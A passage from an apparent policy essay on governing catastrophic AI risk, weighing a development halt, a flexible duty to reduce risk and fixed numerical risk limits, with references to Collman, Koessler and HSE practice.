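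Collman and colleagues argue that existing safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify, and the case for a halt starts there. If nobody can put a limit on the harm, or show that it is sufficiently unlikely, it is reasonable to stop until somebody can. HSE takes the same approach to intolerable risks. But a halt would give up benefits, such as the help that Anthropic's models have given to people who protect critical software. And if only one company halts, its rivals carry on. Koessler and colleagues also see a danger that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A halt would probably need a government or an agreement between companies to sustain it.

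As with self-driving cars, one advantage of a flexible duty is that a developer already within a fixed limit must still make cheap improvements. The duty also lets the developer choose whichever measure works best, which is useful while methods change every few months.

Fixed limits are hard to set as well. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country. Even with an agreed figure, no AI developer could show whether a model met it. A checkable limit has to use something measurable, such as whether two independent teams can break the safeguards within 1,000 hours. But such a measure is only a proxy for the risk and has the same weakness as a capability threshold.

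The flexible duty seems the better choice for harms that are serious but bounded, including many cyberattacks, because developers can estimate the damage well enough to decide which safeguards are worth buying. It is much weaker for a catastrophe with no clear upper bound on the damage, because the comparison of cost and risk can support either decision and the company making it stands to gain from the release. In those cases, someone other than the company should set the risk limit, even if it has to be crude.
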